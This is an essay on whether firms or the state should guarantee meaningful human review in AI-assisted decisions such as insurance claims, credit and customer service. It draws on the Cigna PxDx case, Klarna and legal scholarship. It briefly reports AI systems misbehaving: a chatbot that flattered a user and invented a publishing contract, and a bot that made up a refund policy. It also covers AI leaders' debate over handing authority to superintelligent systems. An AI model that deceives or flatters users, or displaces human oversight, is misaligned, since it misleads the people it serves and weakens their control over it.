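# Self-Regulation or State Mandates for Human Agency in Hybrid AI Decision Systems

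## What a hybrid decision system is and where human agency enters it

A hybrid decision system combines the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a person's judgment to make a decision. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, banks to grant credit, insurers to pay or refuse claims, and public agencies to award benefits. Human agency in this setting is a person's real power to form a judgment and have it change the outcome. Companies, lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether the state or the firms that build and use the software should ensure that people in these systems have that power.

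An American insurance claim shows the parts of a hybrid decision system. In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary", in a letter signed by one of the company's doctors. According to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the practice in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, a Cigna program called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) had flagged the claim. PxDx compares each test with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it, and flags mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds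 on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that it lets doctors reject claims without examining them. Policyholders sued, and Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that a federal judge had let part of their case go ahead. In August 2026, the two sides were still arranging depositions and expected to argue over class certification until March 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). So no court has yet established how the doctors handled the claims.

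PxDx is a lookup list, much cruder than a trained model, but the work is divided in the same way, with software flagging claims and a doctor signing the decisions. Van Terheyden is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The doctor is the reviewer, who checks, approves or overrides the software's output. Cigna is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and because it built PxDx itself, it is also the developer. In other systems, the deployer and developer are often different companies, which matters when deciding who is responsible for an error.

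### Three people whose agency may be at stake

Discussions of keeping humans in control tend not to distinguish the people who operate a system from the people its decisions affect. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system (the judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter) and neglects the person subject to the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *Humanwashing* that hardly anyone describes a decision subject as being "in the loop".

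A user who asks an AI assistant about a choice of their own faces no deployer and no reviewer. Suppose van Terheyden had asked a chatbot whether $350 was worth fighting over. The decision would have been his, but the assistant might have steered him, or he might have let it choose. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for how chatbots treat such users, defines human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. In one group of tests, a simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. The model scores well if it hands the decision back to the user. Ji describes a more serious case, in which a chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems for months, invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and sent him to a meeting that nobody else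 attended.

A rule that helps one of these people a lot may do nothing for another. Van Terheyden had a right of appeal and used it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. The appeal gave the decision subject some agency but gave the Cigna reviewer none, since the next batch of denials could arrive in the same form with the same button. An appeal also helps only the people who file one, and Cigna estimated in one document that 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

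Suppose a rule required every medical director to spend ten minutes reviewing each file. The reviewer would have more time to think, and more patients would probably get the right answer, but patients would still have no way to give their side. Neither rule covers a person using a chatbot alone. Some rules help people in one position and harm those in another. If the law makes reviewers personally liable for each decision they sign, the decision subject gains somebody to sue, but the reviewer is blamed for a judgment they had no chance to form.

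### Agency, autonomy, oversight and the power to contest

Autonomy is the word that writers most often use in place of agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) notes this habit and defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designer intends it to operate without its user. In people, autonomy is closer to choosing by one's own judgment. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Agency* defines agency as the practical capacity to turn autonomous choices into action with real effect. In the Cigna case, choice and effect were separate. Van Terheyden decided for himself at once that the denial was wrong, but for months his view changed nothing. The reviewer's signature did have an effect, but on ProPublica's account there was no judgment behind it.

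Oversight is the job of watching a system to catch its errors for the sake of others. Doing it well requires agency, but a decision subject can have agency without overseeing anything.

The power to contest a decision gives the decision subject one form of agency, but only late in the process. Ji makes this point about recourse research, which works out what a rejected applicant would have to change to get a different result. Such work usually begins after somebody else has fixed the target, such as what counts as creditworthy. Similarly, Van Terheyden could dispute the refusal of his claim but had no say over which diagnoses belonged on Cigna's list.

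In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right to a human decision in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has failed on every ground usually given for it, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl argues that lawmakers should instead foster agency by giving people ways to frame and contest automated decisions before, after and above the point where the machine decides. A reader need not accept this sweeping conclusion to accept the distinction beneath it, that a person can receive a human decision and still have no influence over it.

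### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers, regulators and salespeople all use the metaphor of a loop to describe a person's place in a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual definitions, in which a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

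Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the spatial picture obscures the important distinction. They replace it with a causal test of whether the process could still produce an effective decision without the person. If it could not, the person is in the loop and has a constitutive role. If the process reaches a decision by default, but the person could prevent, modify or override it, the person is on the loop and has a corrective role. An older scale of automation levels puts software that acts if the human approves one step below software that gives the human limited time to veto, as if the difference were only a small increase in automation. For Baum and Laux, the human's role changes in kind between those two steps.

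PxDx denials needed a doctor's signature, so the doctor was in the loop. If each denial had gone out after a day unless a doctor objected, the doctor would have been on the loop. Cigna says the system pays correctly coded claims automatically. A program can therefore have a human in the loop for denials but not for approvals.

Corrective roles also differ in timing. In the role Baum and Laux call synchronous, a person watches in real time and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Only this role lets the person correct the decision on a patient's current claim. In the asynchronous role, the person reviews the logs every week and adjusts the system for future decisions. In the anticipatory role, the person sets limits in advance and revises them based on results.

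The anticipatory role may matter more, though. ProPublica found that in 2014 Cigna officials added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating that the company would then refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying. Those officials had agency in the full sense, because they formed a judgment that changed what happened to thousands of people. Signing each later denial took 1.2 seconds and added very little human judgment.

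### Why being in the loop does not guarantee oversight

The causal test leaves out what the person is thinking, so a doctor who must click "approve" is a gate even if they approve everything by reflex. Under Baum and Laux's definition, such a doctor is not a "human overseer". They reserve that term for someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor operations consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially.

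They go further and define oversight as corrective, something a person does from outside the decision chain. On this view, a doctor who reads every file carefully before signing holds two conflicting roles. That definition seems too strict, since most people would call the careful reading oversight. Still, there is a practical worry that someone whose job is to keep claims moving is badly placed to ask whether claims should move that way at all.

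Judgment can also lose its independence. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the case file with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay. The judge could have reached the same view without the score, but the surgeon needs the overlay to reach theirs. Baum and Laux call the surgeon's situation hybrid intelligence, while the broader term "hybrid decision system" covers both cases. A reviewer who sees only the flag, and not the file, has no independent basis for checking the machine's output. Even a reviewer who has the file may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

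Wilson and colleagues would stop using the "human in the loop" metaphor for deployed decision systems. They trace it to remote-control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. A decision about an insurance claim has no such return path. People instead understand the phrase in its everyday sense, where keeping colleagues in the loop means informing them without expecting them to act. A vendor can advertise a human in the loop and leave the buyer to imagine that the human has control. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

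For anyone drafting a rule, Baum and Laux's repair looks more useful than abolition because an inspector can apply the causal test. But the test only shows where the person enters the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and that deployers should not use one to deflect accountability.

### Quasi-automation

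Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control* (*Policy & Internet*, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that are automated in substance but formally approved by a person. One of Wagner's cases is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long for most emergencies. Another is the border officer who receives a hit from software that analyses passenger records. European border guards have on average 12 seconds per traveller, so in practice the officer searches whomever the software picks out and is held personally responsible for any mistake. The last is the outsourced Facebook moderator, who has a few seconds to judge each image.

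The legal stakes come from a gap. Special safeguards for automated decisions often apply only where no human takes part, so a deployer that adds one, however idle, can step outside them. Wagner proposes seven signs by which to recognise such cases:

- little time for the task
- poor qualification for it
- heavy legal liability on the operator if something goes wrong
- weak support, including psychological support
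- an operator who must adapt to the system, when the system should serve the operator
- missing information
- no authority to change the result, or authority that the operator hardly ever uses

By ProPublica's account, PxDx does very badly on time and information but well on qualification, since the reviewers were physicians. Wagner does not weight the signs, so borderline cases will stay arguable, but a 1.2-second review without the file is not borderline. Rare disagreement is probably the least reliable of the seven signs. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also rarely disagree with it, so an inspector who has only the override rate cannot tell whether a reviewer is diligent.

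Meaningful human review, the opposite of quasi-automation, is review by someone with the authority, time, information and independence to reach a different result. Legal definitions vary in detail. Wagner et al. (2025) frame much the same standard as questions about the reviewer's options, data and time, and the liability attached to the decision. Independence is easy to overlook. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists among its conditions for real oversight that overriding the machine should not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric.

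### Who writes, checks and enforces the rule

Proposals for securing meaningful review range from self-regulation to state mandates, depending on who writes the rules, who checks compliance, and who punishes violations. Under self-regulation, firms do all three themselves, individually or through an industry body. For example, an insurer might promise that a doctor will read every file, and audit its own doctors. A state mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, to give a person a defined role in the decision. Under co-regulation, which lies between the two, private bodies write the rules or check compliance, backed by state powers and penalties. For example, an accredited auditor might inspect the insurer's process, and a public regulator can fine the insurer based on the audit.

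Real cases seldom fall at one point on the scale. Many US states already had a mandate of a sort, since their insurance law required company doctors to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that the team thought PxDx might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the company's lawyers approved it. Cigna also had its own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care, and Courthouse News reported that the judge let claims proceed in view of it. If the plaintiffs are right, both rules covered claims like van Terheyden's, but nobody opened the file. Supporters of state mandates and supporters of self-regulation can each cite the case against the other.

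### What the dispute turns on

Expert opinion was already divided before ChatGPT came out. Between 29 June and 8 August 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked people who work on technology and policy whether, by 2035, smart machines, bots and AI systems will be designed to let humans easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Anderson and Rainie (2023) report in *The Future of Human Agency* that of the 540 people who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

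Pew's results show what some informed people thought in 2022 and support few broader conclusions. The organisers invited more than 10,000 people, and about one in twenty chose to reply. Pew states that the results apply only to the respondents. It also describes the optimists as people who "hope or expect" that humans will stay in control, although hoping for something is different from expecting it. The question was about control over one's own life, so it is relevant to the decision subject and the user but hardly to the reviewer.

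The reasons are more useful than the percentages. Pessimists commonly argued that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to design for individual control, while optimists often said that businesses will protect human agency because the market demands it.

Evidence can help to decide between those views, and much of the wider dispute depends on four questions of fact. Do commercial incentives weaken human control by rewarding deployers for quick reviewers and developers for assistants that please users? Can firms keep to a common standard on their own when a competitor may gain by dropping it? Does requiring a human in the process improve decisions, or does that person mostly just approve what the system produces? And can the state be relied on to protect human agency, given that governments run such systems themselves, at borders and in welfare offices?

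## The case for leaving human agency to industry

People who would leave human agency to firms mostly agree that it matters. They argue that firms have reasons of their own to protect it, and that a statute would protect it less well. Business federations, lawyers who advise internet companies and scholars of technology policy each supply part of the argument, which comes down to four premises:

1. Customers, workers and business clients value human control, so a firm that withholds it loses them.
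2. Liability, discrimination and consumer law already punish bad decisions, however a firm made them.
3. Firms know where a person improves a decision and can rearrange the work quickly, while a statute fixes one design for everyone.
4. Mandates cost small firms the most, and can keep people in places where they make results worse.

The case for self-regulation depends mostly on the claim that customers, workers and clients will punish a firm for removing the person from its decisions. If they don't, the freedom to rearrange the work mostly lets the firm cut staff.

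### Why firms might protect agency without being told to

Supporters of self-regulation expect competition to protect human agency. A bank that makes callers deal with a chatbot loses some of them to a bank whose staff answer the phone. A hospital that buys diagnostic software wants its doctors to be able to overrule it, since the hospital pays for the mistakes. An experienced underwriter whose job is reduced to clicking "approve" can look for another employer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Many of the optimists in Pew's 2022 survey reasoned in much the same way.

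Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the best-known defender of relying on existing law. In the book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that people should by default be free to try new technologies, and that courts and agencies can deal with harm afterwards through tort, contract and consumer-protection law. Air Canada's chatbot supports this view. The bot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to compensate the customer without any need for an AI statute, despite arguing that it was not responsible for what the bot told people. A rule about outcomes also lets the firm decide whether a human reviewer is the best way to avoid lawsuits.

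But a lawsuit happens only if someone notices the harm and thinks it worth suing over. Few people would go to court over a bill as small as van Terheyden's, and the policyholders who did sue Cigna are still waiting for a ruling on class certification. Liability law also protects people only from bad decisions, and a decision can be correct even though nobody involved had any say in it. That is acceptable to someone who values agency only as a way to avoid errors, but not to someone who thinks people are owed a say regardless.

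Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has developed the argument from speed most fully. He describes a "pacing problem" in which technology changes in months, while legislatures take years to pass a statute and seldom revisit it. The proposed remedy is soft law, meaning codes, technical standards and guidelines that set expectations governments cannot directly enforce. An industry body can revise a code in weeks, several bodies can try different codes at once, and a code can apply across borders. Marchant treats soft law as an imperfect answer to a practical problem and acknowledges that firms may ignore it. It would help if a consumer regulator treated a broken public promise as deception, but a private code backed by public penalties is already co-regulation.

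Cigna's PxDx program shows how fixing the design of human review by law could misdirect doctors' time. If a statute required a doctor to consider and sign every denial, doctors would spend their days on individual claims, although the people who decide which tests go on the program's list have far more influence over patients. A firm free to redesign the work could have its doctors review the list instead. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, similarly objects that Colorado's draft rules prescribe more about human review than the state's statute requires and weaken the incentive to conduct it.

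Firms may know less than this premise assumes. IBM surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the same survey found only one AI project in four had delivered the return it promised. A firm that doesn't yet know what its software is good for is unlikely to know where people should be involved in its decisions. Such a firm still seems better placed to find out than a legislature is, but it learns mainly about the errors that cost it money.

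*Autonomy in the Age of Algorithms* (Ludolph, 2025) argues that adding a new fundamental right to digital autonomy to European law would create more duties of justification and compliance, slow innovation and burden smaller players. Ludolph is a lawyer at Fieldfisher, and the article appeared in a magazine published by eco, a German internet industry association that does not necessarily share its contributors' opinions. One likely reason for the burden on smaller players is that legal advice, training materials and record-keeping software cost roughly the same whether a lender decides 500 applications a year or 500,000, so the small lender pays far more per decision. Ludolph gives no figures, however, and lawmakers could exempt small firms or give them more time to comply while still keeping a mandate. The other half of the premise, that a required human can do harm, has some experimental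 support, since people who can override an accurate system sometimes make its results worse.

Ludolph would rather protect some parts of autonomy through responsible design, ethical standards and digital literacy, and warns that overregulation may constrain "precisely the human agency it seeks to protect". But Ludolph also calls private companies a threat to autonomy in the same essay, because their interfaces and incentives steer people without openly coercing them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms will protect agency because their customers want it.

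### Klarna's change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, is the best-known test of whether customers make firms keep human staff. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. According to company figures reported by Fortune (2024), the bot handled two-thirds of customer service chats, the average conversation fell from 11 minutes to two, and repeat inquiries dropped by 25%. Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year.

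In May 2025 Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human, and newspapers reported a U-turn.

Klarna's return to human customer service was modest. By Ivanova's account, the company had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". Human agents had also never disappeared. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped that the new workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents whom Klarna was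 already outsourcing. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, found that it recited documentation and quickly passed the conversation to human support. The change therefore amounted to a public guarantee that customers could reach a person, plus a small experiment in who would staff the service.

Siemiatkowski denied that Klarna was retreating from AI. The headline of OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* summarises his position that the company was giving AI more customer service work, not less. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that, a month after the Bloomberg interview, he was presenting human service as something for VIPs. The shortage of people seems to have been real, since CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* describes the company moving marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service.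 But automation kept growing. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the bot was doing the work of more than 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025).

Figures Klarna published in February 2026 support the same conclusion. Headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022 while revenue had risen 104%, and the company credited AI for the gain in productivity. These figures don't measure how easily a Klarna customer can now reach a person. In November 2026 the company opened a waiting list for an assistant that, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), finds a product at the best price and buys it for the customer.

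Klarna's experience gives the first premise some support. Service got worse, the chief executive worried about the brand, and within about 15 months the company changed its public policy with no regulator involved. A legislature would have struggled to act as quickly. Still, the correction was small and the firm hardly suffered. Calling human service a VIP offering also suggests that companies may provide it mainly to the customers they most want to keep.

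Pressure from customers led Klarna to bring back human agents for them to talk to. Klarna is a lender as well as a shopping service, and an agent who can explain a refusal of credit may have no power to change it. Providing someone to talk to costs much less than providing a reviewer with authority over the decision.

### Customers who can leave and claimants who cannot

Market pressure on a firm works well when customers can see a mistake at once, refuse the product and go to a competitor. A McDonald's drive-through customer could do all of this when the company's AI ordering system gave them an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. The system also tried to add bacon to an ice cream, and McDonald's abandoned it after three years.

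Van Terheyden was in a very different position when Cigna refused to pay for the vitamin D test, because the test was already done and no other insurer would cover it. Patients cannot tell from a denial letter whether a doctor opened the file, and ProPublica needed internal records to find out. Cigna expected few patients to appeal, so even if it had wanted to know how many denials were wrong, it could have learned little from complaints.

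In many hybrid decisions, the person affected isn't the customer. An employer buys the software that screens job applicants, and it loses no business when the software wrongly rejects one of them. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, which chooses the insurer and may care more about the premium than about how carefully doctors read claims. An insurer can gain when a patient with high costs leaves. Someone claiming a state benefit has no other welfare office to go to. An employee who resigns over an automated rota or performance score loses a wage and may find the same software at the next job.

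These differences are matters of degree. A borrower refused by one bank can try another, unless all the banks rely on the same score, and a large employer can bargain with an insurer on behalf of its staff. Skilled workers in short supply also have some leverage. But the first premise is strongest for a shop's chatbot and weakest for claims, benefits and hiring, where people have the most to lose.

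### Letting users and members govern the system

People who cannot leave a system might instead have a vote. In one variant of self-regulation, the people who live with a system write its rules, and the firm that supplies it is only one of several parties with a say. *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) develops the theory, defining such a system as a group of independent members who pursue shared and private interests under rules they have agreed and can change. Some of the members may be software. In a shared office, for instance, an energy-saving program may try to turn off the lights and heating while the people at their desks want them on. In a self-governing office, the occupants settle that conflict through their own rules.

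The paper lists eight features that such a system needs to last. They include terms for joining and for excluding members, procedures for changing the rules while the system runs, monitoring with penalties that members can appeal, and limits on what the group may decide. Members' consent must be informed, meaningful and revocable at will. The rules must also settle how the group deals with outside authorities.

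In insurance, the idea would give decision subjects a kind of agency that an appeal does not. The policyholders who own a mutual insurer could in principle vote on which diagnoses justify a test, or how long a doctor must spend on a file.

Revocable consent is the hard part because members again face the problem of exit. A member who falls ill and dislikes how the insurer handles claims can seldom withdraw without losing cover for that illness. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober raise another difficulty, the "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that even democratic organisations drift towards control by a few. They cite research on participatory budgeting in which people with more education and spare time came to dominate decisions. A vote on claims software would probably attract similar people.

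The theory also leaves room for the state. The paper calls for rights to be protected by law as well as built into the design of systems, and it ends by urging caution. Its examples are shared offices, eco-villages and supply chains that reuse materials, and none closely resembles deciding who gets paid for a medical test. Member government looks like a useful addition to outside rules, particularly for cooperatives and workplaces with strong unions, but a doubtful replacement for those rules.

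### What AI company leaders said in November 2026

Supporters of self-regulation can also point to leaders at the top AI companies, who repeatedly said in November 2026 that humans must stay in charge. Altman told an audience at the DealBook Summit that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

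On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) presented such remarks as an answer to Anthropic, which develops Claude. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had elsewhere said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

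Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its original report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

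Both companies made more specific announcements on 30 November (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement omits where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, largely to improve its security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

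Public statements like these are decent evidence of what executives think their audience wants to hear. Rival companies compete to sound loyal to human control, which fits the premise that people value it. The statements also give journalists and regulators something to hold the companies to. But they are poor evidence of conduct, because it is easy to say that people should stay in charge. A six-week delay is a much bigger sacrifice and deserves more weight, as does OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models in September, which the company says came "at a real competitive cost".

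OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. This is a problem for the case for self-regulation, because cautious companies would need such rules much less if customers reliably rewarded caution.

Almost none of this applies to a doctor signing insurance denials. The executives were arguing about superintelligence and who should govern society, and an insurer could agree with all of it while its reviewers keep signing files they have not opened. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks makes sense for cars and cancer drugs, but it doesn't settle how to handle an insurance claim. Processing a claim is a task that software could complete from start to finish, but refusing one also exercises power over the patient.

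## The case for requiring human agency by law

People who want the law to guarantee human agency rely on two arguments, which campaigners often conflate. The market-failure argument is that firms provide too little human control because the people who need it cannot make firms provide more. The rights argument is that people owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

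The market-failure argument and the rights argument do not depend on each other. If patients could see exactly how every insurer reviews claims and could switch insurers overnight, the market-failure argument would fail, but the rights argument would be unaffected. If human reviewers only added errors, there would be no shortage of human review for the law to correct, but a patient might still have a right to it.

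### Why the market may supply too little human control

Economists say that a market fails when buyers and sellers who each act sensibly still produce too much or too little of something, often because part of the cost falls on an outsider. Applied to human control, the argument takes the limits on customer pressure already described as its first three premises and adds two more:

1. The person who loses agency is often not the deployer's customer.
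2. That person cannot see how the deployer reached the decision.
3. That person cannot go elsewhere.
4. The deployer therefore saves the full cost of a proper review but bears only part of the harm from a bad one, and buys too little.
5. A legal duty to involve a person would make up the shortfall at a reasonable price.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one person looked into it. Taylor had not chosen the check, could not see how it worked and had no other housing programme to turn to. Huq, who opposes a right to a human decision, adds that public agencies may have a financial reason not to correct flawed records.

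A market can also supply plenty of human attention but give it to the wrong people. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which the well-off deal with people and everyone else deals with software, and finds examples in legal services and content moderation. Klarna's plan to offer human service to VIPs fits this definition.

The fourth premise depends on what review costs and on whether spending more on it than rivals do puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. The fifth is the weakest, because a shortage of care in decision-making doesn't show that a human reviewer is the best remedy. A state could instead fine insurers for each wrongful denial, or make them publish how often outside reviewers overturn their denials, and let each insurer work out how to improve. The market-failure argument therefore makes a good case for some legal duty, but it supports a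 duty to involve a person only if that person improves decisions or if people value having a person involved.

### Why one person might owe another a human decision

The rights argument is that some decisions do something to a person as well as establish facts about them. The usual example is a court sentencing a defendant. On this view, doing such a thing rightly takes a quality that machines lack, though writers disagree about what that quality is. The defendant can therefore claim a human decision even if software would get more sentences right. Since defendants cannot buy such a decision for themselves, the state has to guarantee it.

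The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that whoever judges should be someone who could stand in the place of the judged, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could be in the dock next year. The juror's awareness of this ("there but for the grace of God") makes the verdict an act of self-rule, in which a community applies its law to itself. The scholars count this among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they do not claim that juries arose for this reason. On their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

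In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026), which summarises a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the more cautious claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate". Its reasoning is that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules cannot fully explain it.

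Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, if shared vulnerability is valuable because it restrains cruelty, a firm legal ceiling on sentences might restrain it too. Role-reversibility is also too weak a standard for the human decision-maker. A Cigna doctor who holds a Cigna policy meets it, because he or she could receive the same denial letter, even while signing files without opening them.

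Susienka makes a more demanding argument from dignity in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), borrowing the idea of "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. In Susienka's view, a patient who loses cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for that patient's life and endorses it as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and thinks its absence wrongs the patient even if every expert would agree with the machine. Merely reporting a machine's output does not meet this standard, so quasi-automation would violate the patient's right. The argument applies most clearly to doctors and judges, whose roles already give them duties to particular people. Susienka also thinks people who hand over such decisions to machines damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility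 for their society.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automation changes the decision itself when software relies on what it can count and leaves out the rest of a person's life. They also observe that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, so they do not consider just any human reviewer adequate.

The last version of the rights argument is that people have a right to be heard. A hearing lets people supply facts that nobody else has, as Taylor could have done, and treats them as people whose accounts matter. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use software in unemployment benefit cases. The software reads the hearing transcript and evidence and recommends a ruling, which cuts the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee then signs or revises the recommendation, and the agency investigates the discrepancy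 whenever the referee revises it. The claimant's facts still enter the decision, but the claimant may reasonably doubt that anyone with power over the outcome has listened.

### Huq's objection

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds Taylor's case troubling but denies that it justifies a right to a human decision. His article covers decisions, such as those on welfare eligibility and bail, that the state makes in large numbers and where past data allow good predictions. People design, train and maintain every such system, so humans are always involved to some degree. The right must therefore mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone, and Huq asks what that judgment adds.

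Human involvement may not add dignity. An overworked official who ranks people in public, and may dislike some of them, can humiliate a claimant more than an impersonal program does. Huq argues that mercy cannot support a right to human involvement either, because mercy is discretionary, so nobody is entitled to it.

Huq answers the argument from being heard by supposing that everyone refused a benefit may appeal to an official. People who were wrongly refused, like Catherine Taylor, will appeal, but so will people whose claims the machine rightly refused, whom Huq calls Elizabeth Taylors. Officials cannot easily tell the two groups apart, and whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on the merit of the claim. Officials will therefore reverse some correct decisions, and money that a needy claimant could have had may go to someone undeserving. Huq adds that new information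 raised on appeal often cannot change the result, because the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, just as a numerical speed limit leaves no room for argument about reasonable driving.

Huq supports this with evidence from American courts. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a risk score made its predictions less accurate. He also worries that correcting cases one at a time leaves the faulty system in place.

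Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's common performance standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a risk score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it rates at 30% go on to reoffend. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up Huq's idea and suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions.

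Huq's proposal does little to support the case for self-regulation, since it would also put firms and agencies under a legal duty. But it measures that duty partly by normal industry practice, so a careless industry could set itself a low standard.

### Replies to Huq

Huq's example of a hostile official is a weaker objection to the dignity argument than it seems, because on Susienka's view an official who fails to show recognition respect wrongs the claimant in the same way an automated decision does. (Susienka mistakenly cites Huq as an advocate of the right to a human decision.) But this reply makes the right much harder to satisfy, since it now requires an attentive decision-maker with time for each person, which a mass benefits system may be unable to provide.

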